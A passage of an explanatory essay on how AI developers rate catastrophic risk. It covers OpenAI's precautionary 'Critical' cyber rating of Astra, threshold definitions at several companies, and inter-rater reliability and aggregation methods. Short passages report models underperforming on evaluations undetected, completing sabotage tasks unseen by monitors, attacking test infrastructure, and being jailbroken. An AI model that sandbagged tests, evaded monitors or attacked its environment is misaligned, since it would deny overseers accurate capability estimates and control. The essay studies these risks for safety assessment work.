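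By 1 September the company no longer had this doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and described some of the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

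Experts also gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer once the user opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of unusual ability, but a Critical rating still required judgment. To meet the threshold, a model must find unknown flaws of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems, or devise new kinds of attack when given a high-level goal. The published examples come from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it described, but someone still had to decide how many systems counted as "many".

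In the same post, OpenAI assessed the likelihood of harm and concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tried to tempt both models into attacking the systems around a test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

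None of these figures is the probability of a severe attack. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and Astra has classifiers and account monitoring in addition to its refusals, so an attacker's chance might be far lower. A successful jailbreak would be only one step in an attack.

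However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests, which gave the company a reason to accept weaker monitoring. It is unknown how much each finding counted in the final decision.

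### What "cannot rule out" changes

Stricter rules ordinarily apply only after testers show that a model has crossed a threshold, but under a precautionary rating they apply unless testers can show that it hasn't.

Whether this makes sense depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 100 times as bad as protecting a harmless one unnecessarily. The company should then add the safeguards whenever the model has more than a 1 in 101 chance, or about 1%, of being over the threshold. If the first mistake were only twice as bad, the chance would have to exceed one in three. OpenAI could naturally say "cannot rule out" in either case, so outsiders can't tell how worried it was about Astra on 7 August.

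The main argument for precaution is that tests can miss abilities. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, and a low score is less reliable if a model can underperform undetected. Underestimating a model can lead to incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards also take time to build, so a company that waits for certainty may not have them when it needs them.

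OpenAI has since written the same principle into its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the most serious alerts go straight to the company's safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The objection is that raters can hardly ever rule out a danger. Taken literally, the standard would put every capable model in the highest category, so raters must be using an unstated lower limit. A precautionary rating also gives a suspected danger the same label as a demonstrated one. And once a company has accepted the stricter safeguards, it has less reason to pay for the study that would show whether it needs them. OpenAI did keep testing Astra, though, and reached a firm conclusion in under four weeks.

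Unnecessary safeguards also do harm. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If a model is actually below the threshold, defenders lose that help unnecessarily.

The case for precaution therefore seems strongest at the High level, where OpenAI can often reuse safeguards from earlier models. At the Critical level, the framework's guideline is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Halting because a model might have reached that level would be expensive, and OpenAI didn't impose a complete halt in August.

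The firm rating did not bring a halt either, because OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient when it announced that Astra was Critical. It could argue that the controls it had introduced in August were the required standard. But the framework lists required security practices only for High models. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it released Astra under the old version.

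### The promised revision

On 18 August OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. At the end of September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as saying it is still working on a framework to codify these practices. OpenAI said it was building towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

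OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early November. Its *Safety* news page lists none among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, on 5 November the company rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers, Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The 2025 levels were evidently still in use.

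### Thresholds at other companies

OpenAI defines the Critical level and assesses its own models against it. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which wants a public registry of models that cross major thresholds, argues that nobody outside the company can tell whether Critical corresponds to any other developer's level. The developers' definitions alone give reason to doubt that it does.

Anthropic's 2026 policy separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). This is similar to OpenAI's division between High and Critical, but OpenAI would also rate a model Critical if it could make a known, regulated pathogen without human intervention. Anthropic has used a survey of its own staff as part of the evidence on whether a model meets its threshold for automated AI research.

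Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" mark the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no mitigations. They therefore concern initial risk, as OpenAI's thresholds do, and leave residual risk to a later judgment.

For its "uniquely enable" test, Meta first named catastrophes it wanted to prevent, then worked out how a model could contribute to each. Its raters had to consider the whole path to the harm at the threshold stage, whereas OpenAI can leave much of that work until it assesses the safeguards.

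xAI used numbers. Under its August 2025 framework, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests in testing and, until the company dropped its honesty limit, give dishonest answers less than half the time on a separate test. Outsiders with the same test could check a limit like 1 in 20 for themselves, which they can't do with "sufficiently minimize". But it is a limit on answers in a test, not on the probability of harm.

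## Why raters disagree, and by how much

Anthropic gives its overall view of some risks in words. One of these is alignment risk, the risk of serious harm from a misaligned model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, states that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as "very low", and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. Three weeks later, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low". Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 also uses "low".

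Readers can't tell from the words alone how much the risk rose in those three weeks. Two raters with the same evidence could also choose different words if they attach different probabilities to them, have different events or periods in mind, or make different assumptions about the safeguards, or if one measures absolute risk and the other added risk. Raters who choose the same word may still disagree on any or all of these points.

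### What probability a word stands for

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how people interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" in *Verbal probabilities*, an online experiment with 924 participants. They compared the interpretations with a standard for US intelligence reports, in which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. When participants saw only the words, their interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time on average. When the text gave the range in brackets after each phrase, the figure rose to 66%. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up didn't help much.

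That standard would be too coarse for catastrophic risks, because its lowest band is 1 to 5% and the yearly chance of an outbreak in the earlier example was well below 1% even without safeguards.

A one-word rating also doesn't show how the rater dealt with uncertainty. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to its August Risk Report and cites "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Uncertainty can raise a risk rating even if the rater's best guess stays the same. Suppose a rater is 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The best guess is 1 in 100,000, but the average, weighted by those probabilities, is about 1 in 9,200. A rater who reports the average will give a figure about eleven times higher than a rater with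 the same beliefs who reports the best guess.

### Which event, and over what period

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model takes misaligned actions on its own that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". It rates this risk for Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible".

This event includes catastrophes that the model contributes to only indirectly. For example, a model that quietly spoiled a safety experiment might contribute to a disaster years later, after its developer had retired it. The event doesn't include serious misbehaviour that contributes to no catastrophe, such as breaking into a real company's network during a test. A rater who was thinking of break-ins might therefore choose "high" while a colleague who was thinking of catastrophes chose "very low", and both could be right about the event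 they had in mind.

The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A constant chance of 1 in 1,000 per year comes to about 1 in 100 over ten years. "Later" catastrophic outcomes could fall within either period, so raters need to say how far ahead their estimates go.

Raters also have to agree on which models a rating covers. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model" automating research and development. That rating covers a range of models, whereas a system card usually covers one or two. If ten models each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing some harm, the chance of at least one causing it would be about 1 in 100.

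Two posts about the same Anthropic report count different numbers of risks. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three threat models in the August report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, counts four, with non-novel weapons as a separate category. A rater who considers all chemical and biological weapons together may reach a different risk level from one who rates known and new weapons separately.

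### Absolute risk and added risk

A rater can estimate how much risk there is, or how much a model adds to the existing risk. Anthropic sometimes does both at once. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", but higher than for previous Sonnet models. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes a similar rating of Opus 5's risk as very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

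The comparison gives the direction of the change but not its size. A risk that rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 would fit the description, and so might one that rose from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. The first increase is tenfold and the second only twofold, but the second adds far more risk in absolute terms.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate if raters compare each model only with the one before. If each of five successive models carried 20% more risk than its predecessor, the fifth would carry about two and a half times as much as the model that preceded the first, even though a rater could reasonably have reported little change at each step.

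Anthropic also uses comparisons to decide how much new analysis a model needs. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong post, the company did not write a new Risk Report for Opus 4.8 because the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. This saves work and is often sensible, since a weaker model of the same kind is unlikely to be much more dangerous. But any mistake in the rating of Mythos Preview carries over to Opus 4.8.

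### Whether the safeguards work

Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk take safeguards into account. For the pilot report, Anthropic considered the formal and informal safeguards on Claude Opus 4 along with its capabilities and behaviour. In an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic rates the overall risk "very low" and lists safer training environments, alignment assessments, internal monitoring and security controls as its current mitigations. These ratings describe residual risk, so they aren't directly comparable with Google DeepMind's capability levels, which assume no mitigations.

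A small doubt about the safeguards can change an estimate of residual risk. In the outbreak example, the yearly chance was 1 in 10,000 with safeguards and 1 in 1,000 without them. If a cautious rater allows for a 10% chance that the safeguards are not running at all, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 5,300, nearly double the estimate with safeguards.

A safeguard can fail in this way without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic retrospectively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The blog post doesn't show how much harm the gap could have allowed. But if raters assumed the classifiers were running throughout the gap, their rating would have been too low, however carefully they had judged the model itself.

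A rater can remove much of this ambiguity by writing a longer sentence, such as "The chance that this model, with its current safeguards and allowing for their failure, contributes to an outbreak that kills more than 1,000 people in the year after release is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000." If another rater disagreed with that statement, the two would probably realise it.

Raters may still differ over the evidence. METR saw some of Anthropic's non-public material and concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research and development. The LessWrong post on Opus 4.8 makes a similar complaint about that model's alignment rating, questioning whether the behavioural tests measure what they are supposed to, whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and whether model judges are too similar to the model they assess.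 The post doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Someone can think a rating lacks support without believing the true risk is higher.

### One category apart

Small disagreements can become large when a formula combines them. Suppose a company's chatbot sometimes shows one customer's medical details to another. Two engineers score this hazard with NVIDIA's formula, which multiplies frequency, severity and observability, and they differ by one category on each of the five attributes.

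| Attribute | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Low, 2 | Medium, 3 |
| Duration | Intermittent, 1 | Permanent, 2 |
| Speed of onset | Rapid, 1 | Instantaneous, 2 |
| Detectability | Hard to detect, 1 | Latent fault, 2 |
| Predictability | Uniform, 1 | Random, 2 |
| Score | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 |

The two engineers disagree because the scale doesn't specify whether to rate the leak or its consequences, not because either is careless. The first rates the leak and calls the harm intermittent because the fault comes and goes. The second rates the consequences and calls the harm permanent because a stranger who has learned a diagnosis can't be made to forget it.

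Any one of these differences would have raised the score only from 8 to 12. All five together raise it sixfold because they point in the same direction. Differences in opposite directions could have partly cancelled out. For example, if the second engineer had chosen a medium frequency and a transient duration but otherwise matched the first, the score would be 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9. Scores of 8 and 9 look like agreement, although the engineers would still disagree about how often the leak happens and how long the harm lasts.

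A rater who is consistently stricter than a colleague is therefore a bigger problem for this formula than one who is sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers measure *inter-rater reliability*, the degree to which different raters give the same case the same rating. The studies below cover mental-health advice, payment software, open-source projects and medical answers. None of them studied the people who apply an AI developer's safety framework to its models, so they can only suggest how well those raters would agree.

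The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give exactly the same rating, but it doesn't account for agreement by chance. If two people rate almost everything "low", their ratings will usually match even if neither has looked at the evidence.

The *intraclass correlation* estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases, rather than from differences between the raters or from inconsistency. A value of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, and a value near 0 means the ratings are almost no help in telling the cases apart.

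Suppose one rater gives three models scores of 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The raters put the models in the same order, but the second rater always scores one point higher. The version of the intraclass correlation that counts this gap as disagreement gives 0.67. This version is appropriate when the exact level matters, for example because a score of 4 requires extra safeguards.

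*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected if their ratings were randomly shuffled among the cases. If raters disagree half as much as they would after shuffling, alpha is 0.5. An alpha of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less. The calculation can also count a difference of three levels as worse than a difference of one.

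Alpha can be low even when raters usually agree. If two raters each call five out of 100 models "high" risk and the rest "low", but have no "high" models in common, they agree on 90 of the 100 models. Yet alpha is about −0.05, because they would agree about as often if they had each picked their five "high" models at random. They disagree on every model that either of them rated "high", and those are the ratings that matter most. Developers' risk ratings could have the same problem if nearly all of them are "low" or "very low".

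How much raters appear to disagree can depend on how agreement is measured. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave exactly the same score in 60% of the 30 cases and were within one level in 96.7%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41 when it treated every disagreement as equally serious. It was 0.58 or 0.73 with two methods that count smaller disagreements as less serious.

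Agreement to within one level may not be good enough. The two engineers who scored the chatbot were never more than one category apart. In the study by Huang and colleagues, seven of the twelve disagreements were between a 0, meaning the control is missing, and a higher score. Their framework gives an attack its highest feasibility rating when an essential protection scores 0, so a difference between 0 and 1 could change the result. Huang and colleagues expect most such differences to have only local effects, which may be true for a project's overall profile but is less reassuring for the attack in question.

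### Experts who shared a rubric

Raters can disagree even when they are experts with good instructions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The messages covered conditions such as depression, psychosis and addiction, with symptoms that varied in severity and in how openly they were stated. The answers came from four models, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one.

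The psychiatrists rated each answer on eight factors, including the severity of the potential harm, its likelihood and the empathy of the answer. Each factor had a five-point scale with a detailed description of every point. Before they began, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and rating practice examples together.

The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.269 across all factors, so only about 27% of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between the answers. For severity, the correlation was 0.186 and alpha was −0.001; for likelihood, they were 0.161 and −0.014. An intraclass correlation below 0.40 is usually considered poor.

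Even modest disagreements can push alpha close to zero when ratings vary little, so these numbers don't mean that the psychiatrists were always far apart. On severity, the average deviation was only about half a point, even for the model whose answers divided them most. One psychiatrist's ratings averaged 4.73 out of 5 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, so many of them must have been near the top of the scale.

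The paper also contradicts itself about the direction of the harm scales. It first describes 5 as the best rating on every factor, but later treats higher harm ratings as meaning more harm. Reversing a scale for everyone would not change the reliability figures. But if the psychiatrists differed over which end meant more harm, some of their measured disagreement would come from confusion about the scale.

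The psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries, the factor with the lowest reliability, is harder to explain away. This factor measured how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

The interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different standards for what an answer should contain, so they could disagree about an answer even when they agreed on what it said. The stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

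Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement comes from coherent clinical outlooks and that better measurement would not resolve it. The interviews support the first claim, but the second is less certain. A more specific rubric could have required an explicit reminder for any score above 2, and the psychiatrists could probably have applied that rule consistently. Someone would still have had to choose the rule, and consistent scores would not have shown which psychiatrist was right. With only three raters and one calibration session, the study can't show how far clearer rules would have helped.

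Raters also disagreed more in some of the most dangerous cases. Their ratings differed by an average of 0.598 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The difference is modest, but an organisation that tests its raters on routine cases may overestimate how much they will agree about serious ones.

The psychiatrists' severity and likelihood ratings were also closely correlated (0.914). Jafari and colleagues suggest that the raters relied on an overall sense of danger rather than judging the two separately. If so, a formula that multiplies severity by likelihood would count much of the same impression twice.

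### Broad bands and specific questions

Raters agreed much more closely in a study of security threats to shopping agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) examined Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules that lets AI agents buy things for people. One rater first scored the threats. Eight other people from universities and industry then practised on two examples and independently scored 15 threats each from a subset of 25, for 120 ratings in total.

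The raters answered 11 questions from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used method for scoring software flaws from 0 to 10. They also rated ten features of an AI agent that can make an attack on it worse, such as its use of tools or memory, as absent, partial or fully present. Aviv and colleagues then calculated a score and converted it into a severity band, so the raters never had to decide whether a threat was "high".

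The resulting bands matched the original rater's in 111 of the 120 cases (92.5%), and alpha was 0.802. But with only 25 threats, alpha's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.520 to 0.978, so the true reliability could have been anywhere from mediocre to almost perfect.

The bands probably account for some of this success. "Medium" runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so two raters can answer several questions differently and still end up in the same band. A threat that scores 5.5 would need about six half-point increases in the agent features to reach "high". Close to a boundary, a single half-point change can move a threat into a different band. For example, the threat of an attacker feeding misleading information to an agent before it signs a payment scored 7.2 ("high"). If a rater had marked one feature as partial instead of fully present, the score would have been 6.9 ("medium").

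Broad bands hide differences between estimates that fall in the same band and exaggerate small differences between estimates on either side of a boundary. This is acceptable if the decision depends only on the band, but it makes broad bands a poor way to find out whether raters understand the risk in the same way.

Aviv and colleagues also told the raters which system design to assume for each threat, so that they wouldn't give different answers because they had imagined different systems. The same attack can be worse in one design than another. For example, reusing an old payment authorisation scores 6.3 against a single agent and 6.7 against several agents that can act at once.

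CVSS users do not always agree so well. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 of them and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently, even for common types of software flaw. When 59 participants rated the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68% gave different severity ratings. This figure counts people, who may have changed only some of their ratings, so it isn't directly comparable with the 92.5% above. But it does show that the same person can rate a flaw differently on different occasions, which a company can't detect if it asks one expert for one rating.

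### What anchors can fix

An anchor is a written description or example that fixes what a point on a scale means. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) used anchors to rate how dangerous it would be for a patient to follow a chatbot's advice. On the scale for treatment instructions, "stop your insulin" was an example of severity 5, the highest, and a suggestion to try a saline rinse was an example of severity 1.

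Three language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5) rated 1,200 answers that six small models had given to 200 real patient questions. For each answer, they judged whether it contained any of six kinds of risky language and how severe each one was. Their agreement on severity varied widely.

| Kind of language | Alpha for severity |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0.708 |
| How urgently to seek help | 0.659 |
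| Drugs not to combine | 0.624 |
| Treatment instructions | 0.529 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.305 |
| High-risk medicines | 0.193 |

Doshi attributes the gap to the wording of the categories. A judge can recognise a dose from a number and a unit, but needs clinical judgment to decide whether a claim is overconfident. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. The rubric also listed high-risk medicines and hedging words that would stop a claim from counting as overconfident, yet the judges still disagreed about whether these two categories were present at all, with alphas of 0.186 and 0.269. A detailed severity scale can't help much if raters don't agree on whether there is anything to rate. If either category was rare, that would also tend to lower alpha.

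Even if the models agreed closely, they could all be wrong, because they may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. Doshi had not yet compared the models' ratings with clinicians'.

Raters also need evidence that they can all inspect. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the two assessors disagreed mostly when a project's documents described a security practice but they could not find a file that demonstrated it. Their scores differed by two levels only once, when one gave a project's vulnerability scanning a 0 and the other gave it a 2. If the evidence was still ambiguous after a second look, they kept the lower score. That rule makes the final rating more predictable, but it doesn't establish whether the scanning took place.

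The amount of training doesn't explain the differences between these studies. The psychiatrists had a 90-minute calibration session and a description of every point on the scale, while the payment raters had only two practice examples. But the payment raters answered narrower questions, often about how a system worked, which probably mattered more. Their 25 threats also covered a range of severity bands, and a high alpha is easier to achieve when cases vary. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much each factor contributed.

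If the same pattern holds inside AI companies, raters should agree fairly well on whether a model solved a set of hacking tasks, less on whether it gives a novice "meaningful" help, and least on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An anchor could reduce disagreement about meaningful help, for instance by specifying how many more novices must complete a laboratory protocol with the model than without it. No anchor can determine how much risk the public should bear, but a company could at least write down the limit it has chosen. The company could also have several staff members rate the same past models separately, before any discussion, to measure how much a rating depends on the rater.

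## Combining several raters' judgments

A company that asks several people to rate the same risk usually needs one rating at the end. Suppose five people separately estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a severe cyberattack within a year. Two say 0.1%, two say 1% and one says 20%. The company could combine their answers in any of these ways:

| Rule | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 20% |
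| Mean | 4.4% |
| Median | 1% |
| Pooled odds | 0.76% |

If the company's limit is 2%, the model's estimated risk is over the limit when the company uses the highest estimate or the mean, and under it when the company uses the median or pooled odds. If the limit is 0.9%, the estimated risk is under it only with pooled odds. The choice of aggregation rule can therefore determine whether a model passes, even when the raters' estimates stay the same.

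### Formulas and discussion

The *mean* makes sense if the company thinks each rater is equally likely to be right. But here the fifth rater's estimate makes up 90% of the total. If that rater had said 40%, the mean would have nearly doubled, to 8.4%.

The *median* is the middle estimate when the estimates are put in order. If the fifth rater had said 2% or 90%, the median would still be 1%.

*Pooled odds* are the geometric mean of the raters' odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The company multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. One high estimate affects the pooled figure much less than it affects the mean, but one very low estimate affects it much more. If one of the raters who said 0.1% had said one in a million, the pooled figure would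 have dropped from 0.76% to 0.19%, while the mean would hardly have changed. A single estimate of zero would make the pooled figure zero, regardless of the other estimates.

The *highest estimate* is the most cautious choice, and Wisakanto and colleagues use it for disagreements that remain after discussion. But it tends to rise as the panel grows. If each rater has an independent 10% chance of badly overestimating a risk, the chance that at least one rater does so is 41% in a panel of five and 81% in a panel of 16.

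The raters could also talk until they agree. The others may move towards 20% if the fifth rater has noticed that a monitoring system was switched off for a month, or the fifth rater may lower their estimate after realising that they misread the question. The raters couldn't distinguish these cases by applying a formula to their estimates. But people in a meeting may also give way to a senior or confident colleague, and then their agreement is weak evidence about the risk.

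For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a small study by SaferAI, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to create malware successfully with help from an AI model. The experts made their estimates after learning the hardest task that the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They then discussed their estimates for five minutes and estimated again.

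For the easiest exercise, seven experts' first estimates had a median of 28% and a mean of 35%, which was higher because one expert said 75%. After the discussion, that expert said 30%, and the mean fell to 27.7%, close to the median, which stayed at 28%. The expert recorded no reason for the 75%, so the group may have corrected a mistake or talked the expert out of a good point.

The team also left out two other experts' answers after finding that those experts had misread the question. This was reasonable, but choosing whose answers to count also affects the combined estimate, and a company could easily do it without telling anyone.

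### How averaging reduces random error

Averaging works well when raters make independent mistakes, because ratings that are too high partly offset those that are too low. The psychiatrists in the previous section had a single-rater reliability of 0.269, which means that real differences between the answers accounted for about 27% of the variation in their ratings and the raters accounted for the other 73%.

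If three such raters average their scores, the real differences stay the same size but the raters' part shrinks to a third, or about 24. The reliability of the average is then 27 / (27 + 24), or about 0.52. With sixteen raters their part shrinks to less than 5, and reliability rises to 0.85. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same results for any number of raters *n* with a single-rater reliability *R*:

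Reliability of the average = *nR* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*)

A company could therefore get fairly consistent ratings by combining the judgments of people who agree rather poorly with each other. The first few extra raters help most. Going from one rater to three adds about 0.26 to reliability, while going from thirteen to sixteen adds only 0.03.

A reliability of 0.85 means that another panel of sixteen similar people would probably rank the cases in much the same order, but both panels could still be wrong.

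### Errors that raters share

Raters at the same company often read the same test results, have similar training and hear the same arguments over lunch. Their errors are then likely to be correlated. If *s*² is the variance of one rater's error, *c* is the correlation between any two raters' errors and *n* is the number of raters, the variance of the average error is:

*s*² × (*c* + (1 − *c*) / *n*)

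With sixteen raters and no correlation, the variance falls to *s*²/16. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.53*s*². Two independent raters would bring it to 0.5*s*², so the company has paid sixteen people for slightly less precision than two independent raters would give. At that correlation, even a thousand raters couldn't bring the variance below 0.5*s*².

The formula describes how much the raters' errors scatter but leaves out any bias they share. If everyone rates a risk one point too low, the average is also one point too low. For example, a model might deliberately underperform in a test, and every rater who trusted the result would underestimate the risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that tests which fail to bring out a model's full abilities would lower the estimates in all their risk models at once.

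The experts in the malware study may have shared some biases. They all started from the same baseline, a 25% chance that the criminals would succeed without AI. They also saw the exercises in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that this had pushed them to raise their estimate each time.

Discussion can make errors more alike. The team had divided the experts into two groups, and these are the estimates for the fourth of five exercises:

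| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development is much messier than an isolated exercise, and that few criminals would know how to use a model well.

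At least one group must have been far from the right answer, yet each would have looked more reliable after the discussion than before. Nobody had given the overall mean of 48%. Five people are too few to show how often this happens, but the result is a good reason for a company to split its raters into separate groups, since a single panel might have settled on one of these arguments and never heard the other.

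### Raters who exaggerate

So far this section has assumed that raters report what they believe. Suppose seven raters score a risk from 0 to 10, and their honest scores are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8. The mean and the median are both 5. If the two highest raters want more money for safeguards and both report 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.86 but the median stays at 5.

The highest-estimate rule is easier to exploit, because a single rater who reports 10 makes the combined rating 10. Pooling odds gives the most power to a rater who wants a low rating, because one estimate close to zero can pull the result down.

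In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin proved which rules resist this kind of manipulation. He assumed that each person has one ideal outcome and likes the result less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. Under that assumption, nobody can gain by misreporting their ideal if the group uses the median. If the median is 5, a rater who wants 8 can't raise it by reporting 10, because 8 is already above the median. Reporting a number below 5 could only lower it.

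Moulin considered rules that use only people's reported ideals and treat everyone alike. He showed that every such rule that never rewards misreporting takes the median of the reports combined with some votes fixed in advance. For example, a company with seven raters could add six fixed votes of 10, and the median of all thirteen votes would be the raters' highest score. Changing one of the fixed votes to 0 would make the median their second-highest score.

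The highest-estimate rule passes this test even though a single rater can push the result to 10, because Moulin's theorem concerns the final score a rater wants, which may differ from the risk they believe exists. A rater who wants a final score of 8 has no reason to report 10 under this rule. But a rater who believes the risk is 5 and wants a final score of 10, perhaps to protect a team's budget, will report 10, and under Moulin's theorem this counts as an honest report.

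The median is protected in this situation because it takes more people to move it. In the example, three of the four highest raters could report 10 and the median would stay at 5. If all four did, it would jump to 10. The theorem also covers only one decision at a time, whereas colleagues who rate many risks could trade favours, each supporting a high score for the other's project.

The main objection to the median is that it can discard a lone, well-founded warning. If the fifth rater in the cyberattack case has found a real weakness in the safeguards, the median is still 1%, no matter how strong the evidence. This is a serious flaw in safety work, where one engineer may well be the only person who has looked at the relevant part of a system.

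A company could deal with this by using the median as the rating and handling warnings under a separate rule. For instance, if anyone's estimate is more than ten times the median, someone would have to investigate it and respond in writing before release. A rater who had exaggerated would then have to defend the number to colleagues, and one with good evidence would be heard.

### A panel of 272 experts

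The largest recent attempt to combine ratings of AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

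The study covered 24 risks over the following five years. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity. Someone who put 10 points on "catastrophic" was estimating a 10% chance of a catastrophe. The scale described ten types of harm at each level, including these two:

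| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
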